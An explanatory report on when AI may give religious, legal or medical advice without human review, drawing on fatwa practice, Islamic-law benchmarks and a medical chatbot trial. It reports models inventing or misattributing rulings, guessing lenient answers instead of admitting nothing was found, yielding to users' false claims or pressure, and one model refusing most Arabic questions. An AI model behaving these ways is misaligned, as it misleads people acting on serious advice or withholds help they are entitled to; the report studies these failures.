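# When AI may give religious, legal or medical advice without human review, and what that review should look like

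## What is high-trust advice, and what can human oversight of it mean?

High-trust advice is advice that a person acts on in a serious matter without being able to check it, and the person bears the consequences. Examples include a ruling on whether a marriage is still valid, an explanation of an eviction notice, and advice on whether to keep taking a drug. A recipe does not qualify, because the cook can taste the food. People now ask AI systems for all these kinds of high-trust advice.

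The traditional safeguard is to vouch for the adviser, since the person asking cannot test the advice. Muslims take questions of religious law to a mufti, a scholar qualified to rule on them. Jews ask a rabbi, who may pass a hard question to a colleague with greater standing in Jewish law. Catholics ask a priest, whom a bishop has ordained after years of seminary. Lawyers and doctors need training and a licence, which the licensing body can revoke.

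A mufti's preparation can be just as long. Ahmad (2013) sat in on 140 sessions at Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa institution, and describes the training there in *The interconnection of legal and social norms in the practice of fatwa-giving*. A trainee takes a nine-month course in subjects ranging from research methods to social science, then watches colleagues at work for two or three years. The trainee then answers real petitioners under a teacher's supervision until the teacher grants permission to practise alone.

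### Rulings, information and advice

A fatwa is a non-binding ruling that a mufti gives to someone who asks a question about Islamic law. It carries religious authority, but no court enforces it. Its Jewish counterpart is the responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. Rabbis have been writing responsa for about 1,700 years, and later rabbis consult them much as judges consult precedent.

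Ahmad's thesis distinguishes a legal ruling, which jurists derive from the texts, from a fatwa, in which a mufti picks the ruling that suits the case at hand. A mufti does not have to be capable of ijtihad, which is deriving a ruling where no settled one applies, but must understand the petitioner's situation. According to a maxim of the craft, "fatwa changes with the changes in times, places, cases and persons", and the medieval jurist al-Nawawi taught that a fatwa applies only to the person who requested it.

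Lawyers draw a similar line between legal information, a general statement of the law, and legal advice, which applies the law to one person's facts. It is information to say that a landlord must usually give written notice before suing, but advice to tell a particular tenant that the notice taped to her door last Tuesday is defective and that she should file a certain form by Monday. Two Colorado judges explain in *Can Robot Lawyers Close the Access to Justice Gap?* (Colorado Lawyer, 2024) that their state treats advising other people about their legal rights or duties as practising law. Doing so without the required licence is the unauthorised practice of law, which Colorado made a crime in 1905. The line is hard to keep in a conversation because one follow-up about the date on the notice is enough to turn information into advice.

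### How a language model answers

A language model is the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train it on a huge body of text to predict the next fragment of a sentence, then train it further to answer questions. It builds each reply fragment by fragment, each one a probable continuation of what came before. Nothing in that process requires it to look anything up, so a reply may contain a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a source, quotation or fact that the system invented.

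When AI fabricates something in legal advice, it is usually a court case. According to *Colorado Lawyer*, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were the first to be sanctioned for filing an AI-drafted brief with invented citations. In religion, *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that models can make up Quranic verses, misquote the Prophet, and confuse weakly attested reports of his sayings with sound ones.

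Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system searches a chosen set of texts, such as a statute book or a fatwa collection, and the model composes its answer from the retrieved passages, with citations the user can follow. This makes fabrication less likely, but the search can still turn up a passage that does not settle the matter. For example, *Ruling when Husband Utters Divorce Jokingly, or in the State of Intoxication* (2010), from Jordan's state fatwa office, the General Iftaa` Department, states in one line that a divorce a man utters in anger does not take place. In *Divorce Given in Anger and Bid'aa/Innovative Divorce* (2015), the country's Board of Iftaa`, Research and Islamic Studies distinguished three degrees of anger and held that a husband who is angry but in control of himself has validly divorced his wife. A system that found only the 2010 text could quote it accurately and still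 mislead that husband about whether he is married.

### Five roles for an AI system

"Human oversight" covers very different arrangements, depending on what a qualified person looks at and when. The table lists them from the most human involvement to the least.

| Role of the AI system | What reaches the person asking | What a qualified human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Search aid for the expert | The expert's own answer | The sources the system found, before answering |
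| Draft for sign-off | The system's draft, once the expert has approved or corrected it | Every answer, before it goes out |
| Approved answer bank | A stored answer that the system matched to the question | Every stored answer, in advance |
| Free answers with escalation and sampled audit | A fresh answer from the system, or a human's answer to a question the system passed on | The questions passed on, and afterwards a share of the rest |
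| Unsupervised advice | A fresh answer from the system | Nothing |

Escalation means passing a question from the AI system to a qualified human. It often goes with abstention, where the system declines to answer because it may be wrong, but a system can abstain without referring the person to anyone. Advice counts as unsupervised when no qualified human has reviewed the answer, its source text or the system's recent output. A disclaimer does not count as review. Courtroom5, a company described in Colorado Lawyer, sells people without lawyers a tool that recommends next steps in their cases, but states on its website that it does not give legal advice.

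Fatwa offices have worked out several of these arrangements among humans. One example of sign-off is Sofu's *Eye Drops Whilst Fasting*, an answer from a British fatwa service that carries the writer's name and, below it, the name of the mufti who "checked and approved" it. Ahmad's thesis describes a routine for escalation in Cairo, where questions go from trainees to junior muftis, then to senior muftis and their committee, and finally to the Grand Mufti, who mostly sees new or complicated cases. Few of the cases Ahmad watched were escalated.

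The approved answer bank has a precedent in the distinction scholars of fatwa-giving draw between issuing a fatwa and narrating one. Someone who cannot derive a ruling may still relay a qualified mufti's ruling to another person in the same circumstances. An answer bank automates the relaying. But the narrator in Cairo is a trained person who must first establish that the circumstances are the same. An answer bank leaves that step to software, so scholars have approved the answer but not how the software matches it to the person asking. Jordan's one-line fatwa on anger could have every approval and still be given to someone whose circumstances it doesn't fit.

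Existing AI services fall in different parts of the table. Ahmad's chatbot survey mentions Dubai's Virtual Ifta, which the emirate's Islamic affairs department launched to answer a fixed set of common questions, and robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that can connect a pilgrim to a scholar by video. It also lists apps such as SheikhGPT, which adopts the persona of a virtual scholar and aims to give fatwa-like answers on a wide range of topics. SheikhGPT discloses little about how it works, but unless someone checks its answers behind the scenes, its advice is unsupervised.

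Having a human involved does not by itself make any of the supervised roles safe. Sign-off protects people only if the reviewer checks the work, and the lawyers in *Mata* put their names to a brief they had not verified. A large part of the worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sign-off is also slow. Dar al-Ifta's records show its output growing from about 3,000 fatwas a year to half a million or more, with a staff in the low hundreds, and having a second person read each one would be very expensive. Escalation catches only the questions that the system flags. Sampled audit finds errors after people may have acted on them, so it mostly benefits people who ask later.

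### Four questions

How much those weaknesses matter depends on whether a mistake can be undone, how much the adviser must learn about the person asking, and who else the answer affects. Four ordinary questions differ considerably on these points.

Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using non-nutritive antibiotic eye drops and contact lenses solution while fasting*, says that eye drops do not break a fast, even if they reach the throat, because the eye is not an open passage into the body. Of the four Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi and the Shafi'i lean towards this view, while Maliki and Hanbali scholars hold that a drop which reaches the throat does break the fast. So an adviser needs perhaps two facts, the school the person follows and whether the drop reached the throat. A believer who learns later that the fast was broken can make up the day, and nobody else is involved. The more likely error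 is to apply the answer for eye drops to nose drops, which can break a fast if they travel far enough, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *What is the ruling for using nose drops and ear drops*. An approved answer bank looks well suited to a question like this, provided it distinguishes eye drops from nose drops.

Islamic law allows a husband to divorce his wife by pronouncement, so a quarrel can raise the question of whether a divorce spoken in anger is valid. According to the Jordanian Board, scholars agree that it is invalid if the man was too enraged to know what he was saying, and valid if he was merely cross. They disagree about anger between these extremes. Most count the divorce as valid, but a minority that includes the medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya does not, and Jordan follows the minority.

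The number of pronouncements matters too. Darul Ifta Birmingham's *Does Triple Talaq Given in Anger Count as Valid?*, replying to a wife under Hanafi law, holds that three clear declarations end the marriage irrevocably, even if made in anger. Jordan's Board counts repetition in a single sitting as one divorce. This difference has large practical consequences because, after a third valid divorce, the couple cannot remarry unless the woman has first been through a genuine marriage to another man (General Iftaa` Department, 2023). A wrong answer can separate a couple who are still married, or keep a couple together when their own beliefs say the marriage is over.

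The facts that decide such a case emerge only through questioning. In the 115 divorce sessions in Ahmad's thesis, the muftis' standard question was what the husband had intended by his words. Many husbands confused what they intended with what they wanted, and one had to ask what the mufti meant by "intention". Wives usually spoke after their husbands, if the mufti consulted them about the pronouncement at all, while a chatbot gets only the account of the person typing.

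Jordan's General Iftaa` Department will not handle these divorce cases remotely. Its *Divorce Fatwa* (2009) declined to answer a man who had written in through the department's website after a heated argument with his wife. The husband has to visit a mufti and give every detail, and in some cases the wife must come as well. The department also refuses such questions by telephone, partly because some callers, having heard the answer, change the question until they get an answer that suits them. People can easily do the same with a chatbot, with no mufti there to notice.

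How should a tenant answer an eviction notice when the reply is due in five days? The deadline matters as much as the law, because in many American courts a tenant who misses it can lose by default, and getting such a judgment set aside is much harder than filing on time. The right reply depends on the place, the lease, the rent record, and how the landlord delivered the notice. The outcome affects the landlord and everyone in the household. People also commonly face this question alone. According to Colorado Lawyer, roughly 98% of defendants in Colorado's county court civil cases had no lawyer in 2023. A careful human review that takes a week would come too late for this tenant, whereas the divorcing couple can usually wait for an appointment.

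A patient can usually renew a blood-pressure drug, and refusing needlessly is also dangerous, since untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke. An adviser needs recent readings, a list of the patient's other medicines and, for some drugs, blood tests of kidney function and potassium. The adviser also needs to know whether the patient is pregnant, because several common blood-pressure drugs can injure a fetus, which is the main risk to a third party. A clinician can correct most wrong renewals at the next visit, but can't undo a stroke or a birth defect. The facts are easier to establish than in the angry husband's case, where they have to come from a reluctant witness, because most are numbers or entries in a medical record that software can compare with a list of limits. But a renewal also requires a prescription, which the law generally allows only licensed professionals to write,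 so a system that handled the whole request would be acting on the patient's behalf as well as advising.

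## How reliable are AI answers to questions of religious law?

Leading language models correctly answer about 85% of multiple-choice questions on Islamic law. When the same models write their own answers to a different set of questions, about 65% of the answers are fully correct. Neither figure measures how well the models find out what happened in a case, which takes up much of a mufti's time when the case is a divorce.

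### Multiple choice and written answers

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. The questions cover the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did) and fiqh, the law that jurists derive from both. The models' average scores across the three subjects ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and all the models built specially for Arabic scored below the leading general ones. Language models wrote the fiqh questions from a reference book on the four Sunni schools. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked 213 of them and approved 207.

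In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model can recognise an answer it could not have produced. Someone asking a chatbot about a marriage doesn't give it options, so tests that require written answers are closer to real use. In both of the main written-answer tests, an AI grader compared each answer with a reference answer, and people graded a sample to check the grader.

In the earlier test, *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) took 120 questions from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, on subjects such as prayer, fasting, marriage and divorce. They asked for the ruling of each of the four Sunni schools on every question, in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 items. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of six models, with 46% of its answers fully correct in English but only 28% in Arabic, the language of the original rulings. In English it also did much better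 on Hanafi law (56%) than on Maliki law (37%), perhaps because more Hanafi material is online. Strict marking lowers these figures, since an answer with relevant but unrequested detail could count as only partly correct. GPT-4o was entirely wrong less than a fifth of the time in either language.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on questions from older books. An expert in Islamic law drew 718 questions from 38 legal texts, written over some 1,200 years and representing seven schools, both Sunni and Shia. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct, and a small Llama model did worst, with 31%. Giving the models worked examples first barely helped, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge rather than simply misunderstanding the task.

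The models were better at explaining why a rule exists than at stating exactly what it requires. GPT-5 correctly answered 78% of the questions about a rule's rationale, but only 47% of those that asked for a list of legal conditions, which the expert had classed as easier. This is a problem for people seeking advice, because the validity of a contract or a marriage depends on the conditions, but a lay reader can follow the reasoning and be impressed by it.

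Three models took both the multiple-choice test and the written one:

| Model | Multiple choice (fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU) | Written answers (IslamicLegalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 62.8% |

The two tests differ in their questions as well as their format, so the format may not explain the whole drop. The order of the models also reverses, but small gaps on the written test mean little because its overall score is an unweighted average of 13 task types. Five questions comparing schools count as much as 267 about whether a named book covers a topic, and one more right answer among those five would raise a model's total by 1.5 points.

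Overall multiple-choice scores rose from 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 93.8% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash, which leaves little room for further improvement. Progress on written answers is harder to measure. GPT-4o's 46% and GPT-5's 68% come from different questions, so the 22-point difference is not a reliable measure of improvement. The newest models tested in these studies were from Google's Gemini 3 family. Companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher on the same questions.

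### What retrieval adds

Ansari is a chatbot built to answer from Islamic sources. Its developers, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, report in *Ansari* (2026) that it has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023, and that each conversation currently costs about ten US cents. For each question, a general-purpose language model decides whether to search the Quran, collections of hadith, an 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law or a work of Quranic commentary. After processing the results, it can search again, up to ten times, before it writes an answer with citations.

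The chatbot Ansari answers under a set of standing instructions called the system prompt. It may cite only what it has found, must present the main positions where scholars differ, and may not declare one legitimate position correct. The developers had to decide in writing whose interpretation to favour and where the chatbot's authority ends, so they regard the prompt as much as a theological document as a technical one. They publish it so that anyone can inspect it.

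Ansari ranked first on the public IslamicMMLU leaderboard in May 2026, with 94.2%. On the fiqh questions alone it scored 87.2%, below the 89.1% that Gemini 3 Flash scored without Ansari's library. IslamicLegalBench also tested Ansari and found 64.5% of its answers correct, slightly fewer than GPT-5's. It classed 21.4% of Ansari's answers as hallucinated, against 21.3% for GPT-5, but this counts every incorrect answer as well as partly correct answers with invented content, so the figure does not isolate fabricated sources. Retrieval brought no visible advantage on this test, probably because the questions come from classical legal manuals, while Ansari searches scripture, commentary and an encyclopedia.

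Retrieval helps much more when the model knows little already. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small, openly available models on 3,810 short-answer questions, and most scored below 30%. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest, scored 22% on its own, 39% when given relevant Quranic verses, and 49% when it could search repeatedly. The best combination of model and search reached 57%.

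Citations need checking even when an AI system has looked them up. For *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Ansari and the Qatari model Fanar write essays on 50 titles taken from Islamic scholars' blogs. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which wasn't told which system wrote each essay, looked up the verses and sources and gave scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.38 for citations, Ansari 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. GPT-4o also scored higher than Ansari for Islamic accuracy, but a second agent that compared the essays side by side judged Ansari's the most accurate on 42 of the 50 titles. One human evaluator looked over the agents' work. Because the two agents disagreed so much, the study is better evidence that all three systems cite imperfectly than that any one of them is best.

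The strongest evidence for Ansari comes from the smallest sample, in which people rated its answers to 34 questions during Ramadan and found no fabrications. But if 8% of its answers contained a fabrication, a sample of 34 would still contain none about 6% of the time. Users mostly complained that the chatbot got stuck in loops, was plainly wrong or did not answer the question. It also gave some people the previous year's dates for Ramadan, a mistake that a library of classical texts would not prevent.

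### Four kinds of error

An accuracy score combines mistakes that have different causes. An AI system can invent or misattribute a text, present one school's view as the only one, apply a sound rule to the wrong facts, or change its ruling because the user argues.

AI can invent quite specific religious rules. According to Kadous and colleagues, ChatGPT was telling users in mid-2025 that washing the knees is a preferred part of the ablution before prayer, though no verse, hadith or school of law mentions it. Misattribution is harder to notice, because the source exists. For *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026), Jana asked GPT-4o in June 2025 what 14 named scholars and institutions had ruled about yoga. It answered that the preacher Assim al-Hakeem permits it, but quoted a different scholar named al-Hakeem and linked to a video in which Assim al-Hakeem forbids it. For a fatwa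 office in Zambia, it cited a ruling on fire cupping as a fertility treatment.

Jana counts eight of the 14 answers as wrong. Three of those are debatable, since by Jana's own summaries the Egyptian, Malaysian and IslamWeb fatwas leave some room for purely physical exercise, which is roughly what ChatGPT reported. In the other five, ChatGPT reported a prohibition as a permission. In three of those five, it had failed to find a fatwa that was available online and guessed at a lenient answer instead of saying it had found nothing. Fourteen questions on one topic are too few to establish how often this happens, but people who want to do yoga are unlikely to double-check an answer that permits it.

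The right answer can depend on which school of Islamic law a believer follows. Shafi'i jurists hold that the community as a whole must ensure the five daily prayers take place in congregation, Maliki jurists recommend attending, and Hanbali jurists make attendance each individual's duty. A chatbot that replies only "it is recommended" therefore gives a Hanbali the wrong ruling. To test whether models favour particular schools, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions that name no school and offer the four schools' rulings as options. A neutral model would pick each school's ruling about a quarter of the time, but many models chose some schools' rulings more often than others. Ansari favoured the Shafi'i school, despite its instructions on disagreement.

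Forcing a chatbot to choose one answer may overstate the problem, because it can set out all four positions when writing freely. In a survey of Islamic chatbots, Ahmad argues that in practice they tend to give a single fluent answer, from which the user cannot tell whether a rule is settled or contested, but does not measure how often this happens.

### The right rule and the wrong facts

An AI answering the divorce question can easily apply a sound rule to the wrong facts. Suppose a husband writes that he was furious last night and told his wife three times that she was divorced, and asks whether they are still married. He doesn't say how angry he was, whether he had divorced her before, or which school or authority the couple follow. The table applies two rulings described earlier, one from Jordan's Board of Iftaa` and one from the Hanafi fatwa service in Birmingham. Its first row relies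 on the consensus that the Board reports.

| What happened | Jordan's ruling | Birmingham's Hanafi ruling |
|---|---|---|
| He was too enraged to know what he was saying | Still married | Still married |
| His anger fell between that extreme and ordinary annoyance | Still married | Marriage irrevocably over |
| He was cross but in control, and had never divorced her before | One divorce, after which they may reunite | Marriage irrevocably over |
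| He was cross but in control, and had validly divorced her twice before | Third divorce, so they cannot remarry unless she first marries another man | Marriage irrevocably over |

A retrieval system might find the Jordanian ruling, take "furious" to mean anger strong enough to invalidate the divorce, and tell the husband that he is still married, with a genuine citation. But if he was in control of himself and had divorced his wife twice before, the same ruling means that the marriage is over. Checking the citation or giving the system better sources would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from the husband's own word, "furious", which nobody asked him to clarify.

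A mufti would ask for details missing from a question, and Atif and colleagues argue that a competent AI system must do the same in complicated matters. Their own test does not measure this because they chose to cover each school's settled rulings rather than fatwas. Bhatia and colleagues also used only questions with one agreed answer. In IslamicMMLU, any reply other than a single letter counts as wrong, even if the model asks which school the person follows. IslamicLegalBench allows one question and one reply, so a model cannot get missing details before answering.

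These benchmarks therefore measure whether a model knows the law, and a score of 90% does not mean the husband has a 90% chance of a correct answer. His chance could be higher if his case is simple and he describes it fully, or far lower if he leaves out the earlier divorces. People do bring such questions to chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 Ansari conversations, requests for practical guidance were about as common as requests to understand the religion.

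### Answers that change when the user argues

If the chatbot tells the husband that the divorce counts, he may reply that he was angrier than he first said. The answer should change if this is true, but not if he is changing his story to get the ruling he wants, as Jordan's fatwa office says some of its telephone callers do. The chatbot has only his word to go on. It is clearly wrong, though, to change its answer when he has added no facts, for example because he insists that it is mistaken.

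The closest IslamicLegalBench comes to a systematic test is a set of 51 questions that each contain a false claim. In one, the false claim is that Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, required the parties to state eight conditions in a salam contract, a sale with payment now and delivery later. He required six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. The open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86% of the false claims, GPT-5 accepted 18%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 8%, and Ansari accepted 4%.

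It is easier to test whether an assistant spots a false claim in an opening question than whether it holds firm through a long argument. Kadous and colleagues report results from JaleesBench, which they describe as a test of whether an assistant keeps an appropriate stance under pressure. Ansari scored highest of the systems tested, and adding one page of instructions on steadfastness raised its score under pressure from 0.48 to 0.84. This improvement takes little work, but it also means that firmness can depend on a page of text that a developer may rewrite at any time.

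*Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?* (Koru, 2026) describes an informal trial of the same kind, an attempt to argue two chatbots out of the official answer. The essay discusses Turkey, where Google searches asking whether something is religiously permitted rose from the mid-2000s and have declined in the 2020s. Koru guesses that people are asking chatbots instead. Turks who searched for a ruling could already choose among the state's religious directorate, independent websites and YouTube preachers. With a chatbot, they can keep objecting within one conversation.

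### Declining to answer

A model that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. The leading models almost never did this on IslamicLegalBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3.7% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 0.1%, although about a third of their answers were not fully correct.

Atif and colleagues tried to make the models cautious by warning them to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt or face jail. In Arabic, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then declined 90% of the questions and got 1% wrong. In English it declined 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o, given the same warning in English, declined none and got about 45% wrong. A sterner warning led Fanar to decline 84% of the questions in Arabic but 4% in English. The sample was small, with 48 questions in each language, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. The questions were the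 same in both languages, so the difficulty of the law alone cannot explain the models' caution, which depended heavily on the language.

By refusing so often in Arabic, Gemini probably withheld many answers that were at least partly right, since only 23% of its Arabic answers had been entirely wrong without the warning. A system that declines nine questions in ten is of little use to a believer who can't reach a scholar.

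### Other religions

None of these scores applies to Jewish, Christian or Hindu questions. Kadous and colleagues cite a cross-faith benchmark called AllFaith, but they describe it as measuring how AI answers represent religions, which is different from whether a ruling is correct. Mushtaq and colleagues mention a 2024 study of theological education that documented invented biblical citations, so fabrication is not limited to Islamic texts.

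The Islamic results give some reason to expect uneven performance in other religious traditions. GPT-4o did better in English than in Arabic, and better on the school of Islamic law with the most material online. Much of the rabbinic literature that a responsum draws on is in Hebrew and Aramaic, and many Hindu customs vary by region and community. A model's accuracy on English questions about widely discussed Christian doctrine would be a poor guide to its accuracy on Jewish law or Hindu custom.

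## Do people decide better on legal and medical matters when they ask an AI?

In the main trial on this question, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical problem chose the right level of care no more often than people who used whatever sources they normally would. They were also less likely to name a condition that could explain the symptoms. The three chatbots, all 2024 models, did much better when researchers gave them the same cases directly. Newer models might help people more. There appears to be no comparable trial for legal advice, so the evidence there covers models' legal knowledge and what people type to them, but not what people do afterwards.

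### Model accuracy and user outcomes

To find out whether an AI helps people make the right decision, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. Measuring model accuracy, which is how often the model is right when researchers give it a complete question, can't replace that comparison. Users may describe their problem badly or misread the reply, so even a very accurate model can leave them no better off. A mediocre model can still help people who would otherwise guess.

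Most published scores measure model accuracy. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini correctly answered 97.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions, ahead of two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The test did not involve people using those answers to make decisions, such as whether to go to hospital.

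### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models alone, people using them, and people without them on the same cases. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

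The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source they normally used at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

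| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | A little under half | About the same as people using a model |

The figure of "a little under half" comes from the trial's odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users.

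The gap between 95% and 34% is in naming conditions. Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient's safety, and the gap is smaller there, partly because the models were mediocre at it even on their own. Llama 3 on its own chose correctly 48.8% of the time, and its lead over its users was not statistically significant. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

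The trial found neither benefit nor harm from using these chatbots to decide what level of care to seek. On the project's website, Bean and colleagues tell readers they are "better off using online searches" or their own judgment. That fairly summarizes the results on naming conditions but is too strong for the results on level of care.

The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, and did not have the fear that might make a real patient more careful or more muddled. They had only the written scenario, so they could not check a symptom when the chatbot asked about it, as a real patient could. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would shift the results.

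Two cheaper tests failed to predict how well the participants would do. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. In the second, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios than real people did.

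### Where the right answer gets lost

The tenant with the eviction notice could get good information and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the paper taped to her door is a court summons, and she has five days to file a written answer. She has never seen a summons before. She tells a chatbot that her landlord has taped an eviction notice to her door and that she is two months behind on rent because he won't fix the heating, and she asks what to do. But people also use "eviction notice" for a landlord's letter demanding the rent.

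She has left out the deciding fact, that the paper comes from a court, because she doesn't know it makes a difference. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the information the model needed.

The chatbot could settle the point by asking whether the paper has a case number, but it assumes that the landlord wrote it. In seven of those 16 medical conversations, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the other nine, the user never mentioned them.

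The chatbot then tells her that she could offer to pay what she owes in instalments, write to the landlord about the heating, call a legal aid office or, if she has received court papers, file an answer before the deadline. All of this is sound, but the step she needs comes last, and she doesn't realise that she has received court papers. In the trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 medical conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

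The tenant writes to her landlord because she is angry about the heating and a letter feels like a reply. But she has not answered the court, so on the sixth day the landlord can ask it for a default judgment. The trial's participants also chose poorly. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than the 34% they would have got by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

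A lawyer who read the tenant's conversation might not find a false sentence in it. And if a researcher gave the same chatbot a test question in which a tenant received a summons on Tuesday and has five days to answer, it would very likely reply that she must file an answer.

Working alone from the full scenario, the models in the trial named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with a user, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of users then included one in their final answer. More was therefore lost after the model mentioned a relevant condition than before. A chatbot that asked better questions would fix only the earlier loss. To fix the later one, it would have to make clear which option mattered most, for example by telling the tenant to look for a case number before doing anything else.

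Some failures came from the chatbot rather than the users. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### Newer models

None of the three models in the trial is close to current. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. One of the trial's authors, a GP, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name the studies. The triage tests of 2026 models described below involve no human users, so they can't show whether people decide better with newer models.

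The tests show that newer models still make serious mistakes even when no user is involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and found that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies.

A later test on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, produced much better results. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The drop from 52% to 8% doesn't measure OpenAI's progress, because the two tests used different products and different cases, and the choice of cases can also affect the score.

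Models also do worse when they have little information about the case, which is when most patients would consult one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor considers while facts are still coming in.

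There doesn't seem to be a published trial of ordinary people using a 2026 model. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial than Oxford's, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with ordinary internet search. It ended in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published.

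### Chatbots that ask questions first

OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health as the test did, for a single reply to a written case. A spokesperson quoted in *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* said the service is meant for conversations in which people add context through follow-up questions. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the service is safer in normal use. The Oxford participants could send as many messages as they liked, and the models still did worse in conversation than on the written case.

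The objection has more force if the chatbot itself asks the questions. Google researchers built one that does. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which 163 people in total discussed their own health questions with AI. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated the questioning chatbot more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. They valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. But the ratings don't show whether participants made better decisions, because people can be very satisfied with advice that sends them to the wrong place for care.

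In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on AI assistants in general, people whose assistant had asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they also spent less time reviewing its answer and were more likely to accept a wrong answer unchanged.

A question about the case number would still clearly help the tenant, because it brings out the decisive fact. The danger is that a chatbot will ask about the rent, the lease and the heating but never about the court, leaving her more confident but no better informed. Whether questions help on balance depends on how often they bring out the decisive fact, which satisfaction ratings can't measure.

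### What legal tests leave out

Test questions may differ from real ones more in law than in medicine. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) write that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions prepared by someone with legal training. The facts are in order, irrelevant ones have been removed, and the stage of the proceedings is clear. Lou and Shin call that preparation "lawyering". They argue that benchmark scores show the most a model can do for a person who has a lawyer, although legal AI is usually justified by the needs of people who don't have one. Medicine has the same problem, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap", meaning the difference between a prepared case and a patient's first contact.

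People without legal training prepare their cases less well than lawyers do. Lou and Shin cite a 2022 experiment with a mock online court, in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower overall, though some lay claims did well and some lawyers' claims did poorly.

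Lou and Shin tested how untidy questions affect three small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), using 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They inserted typing errors, as often as every second word, or padded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. The models' accuracy generally fell, and their ranking changed.

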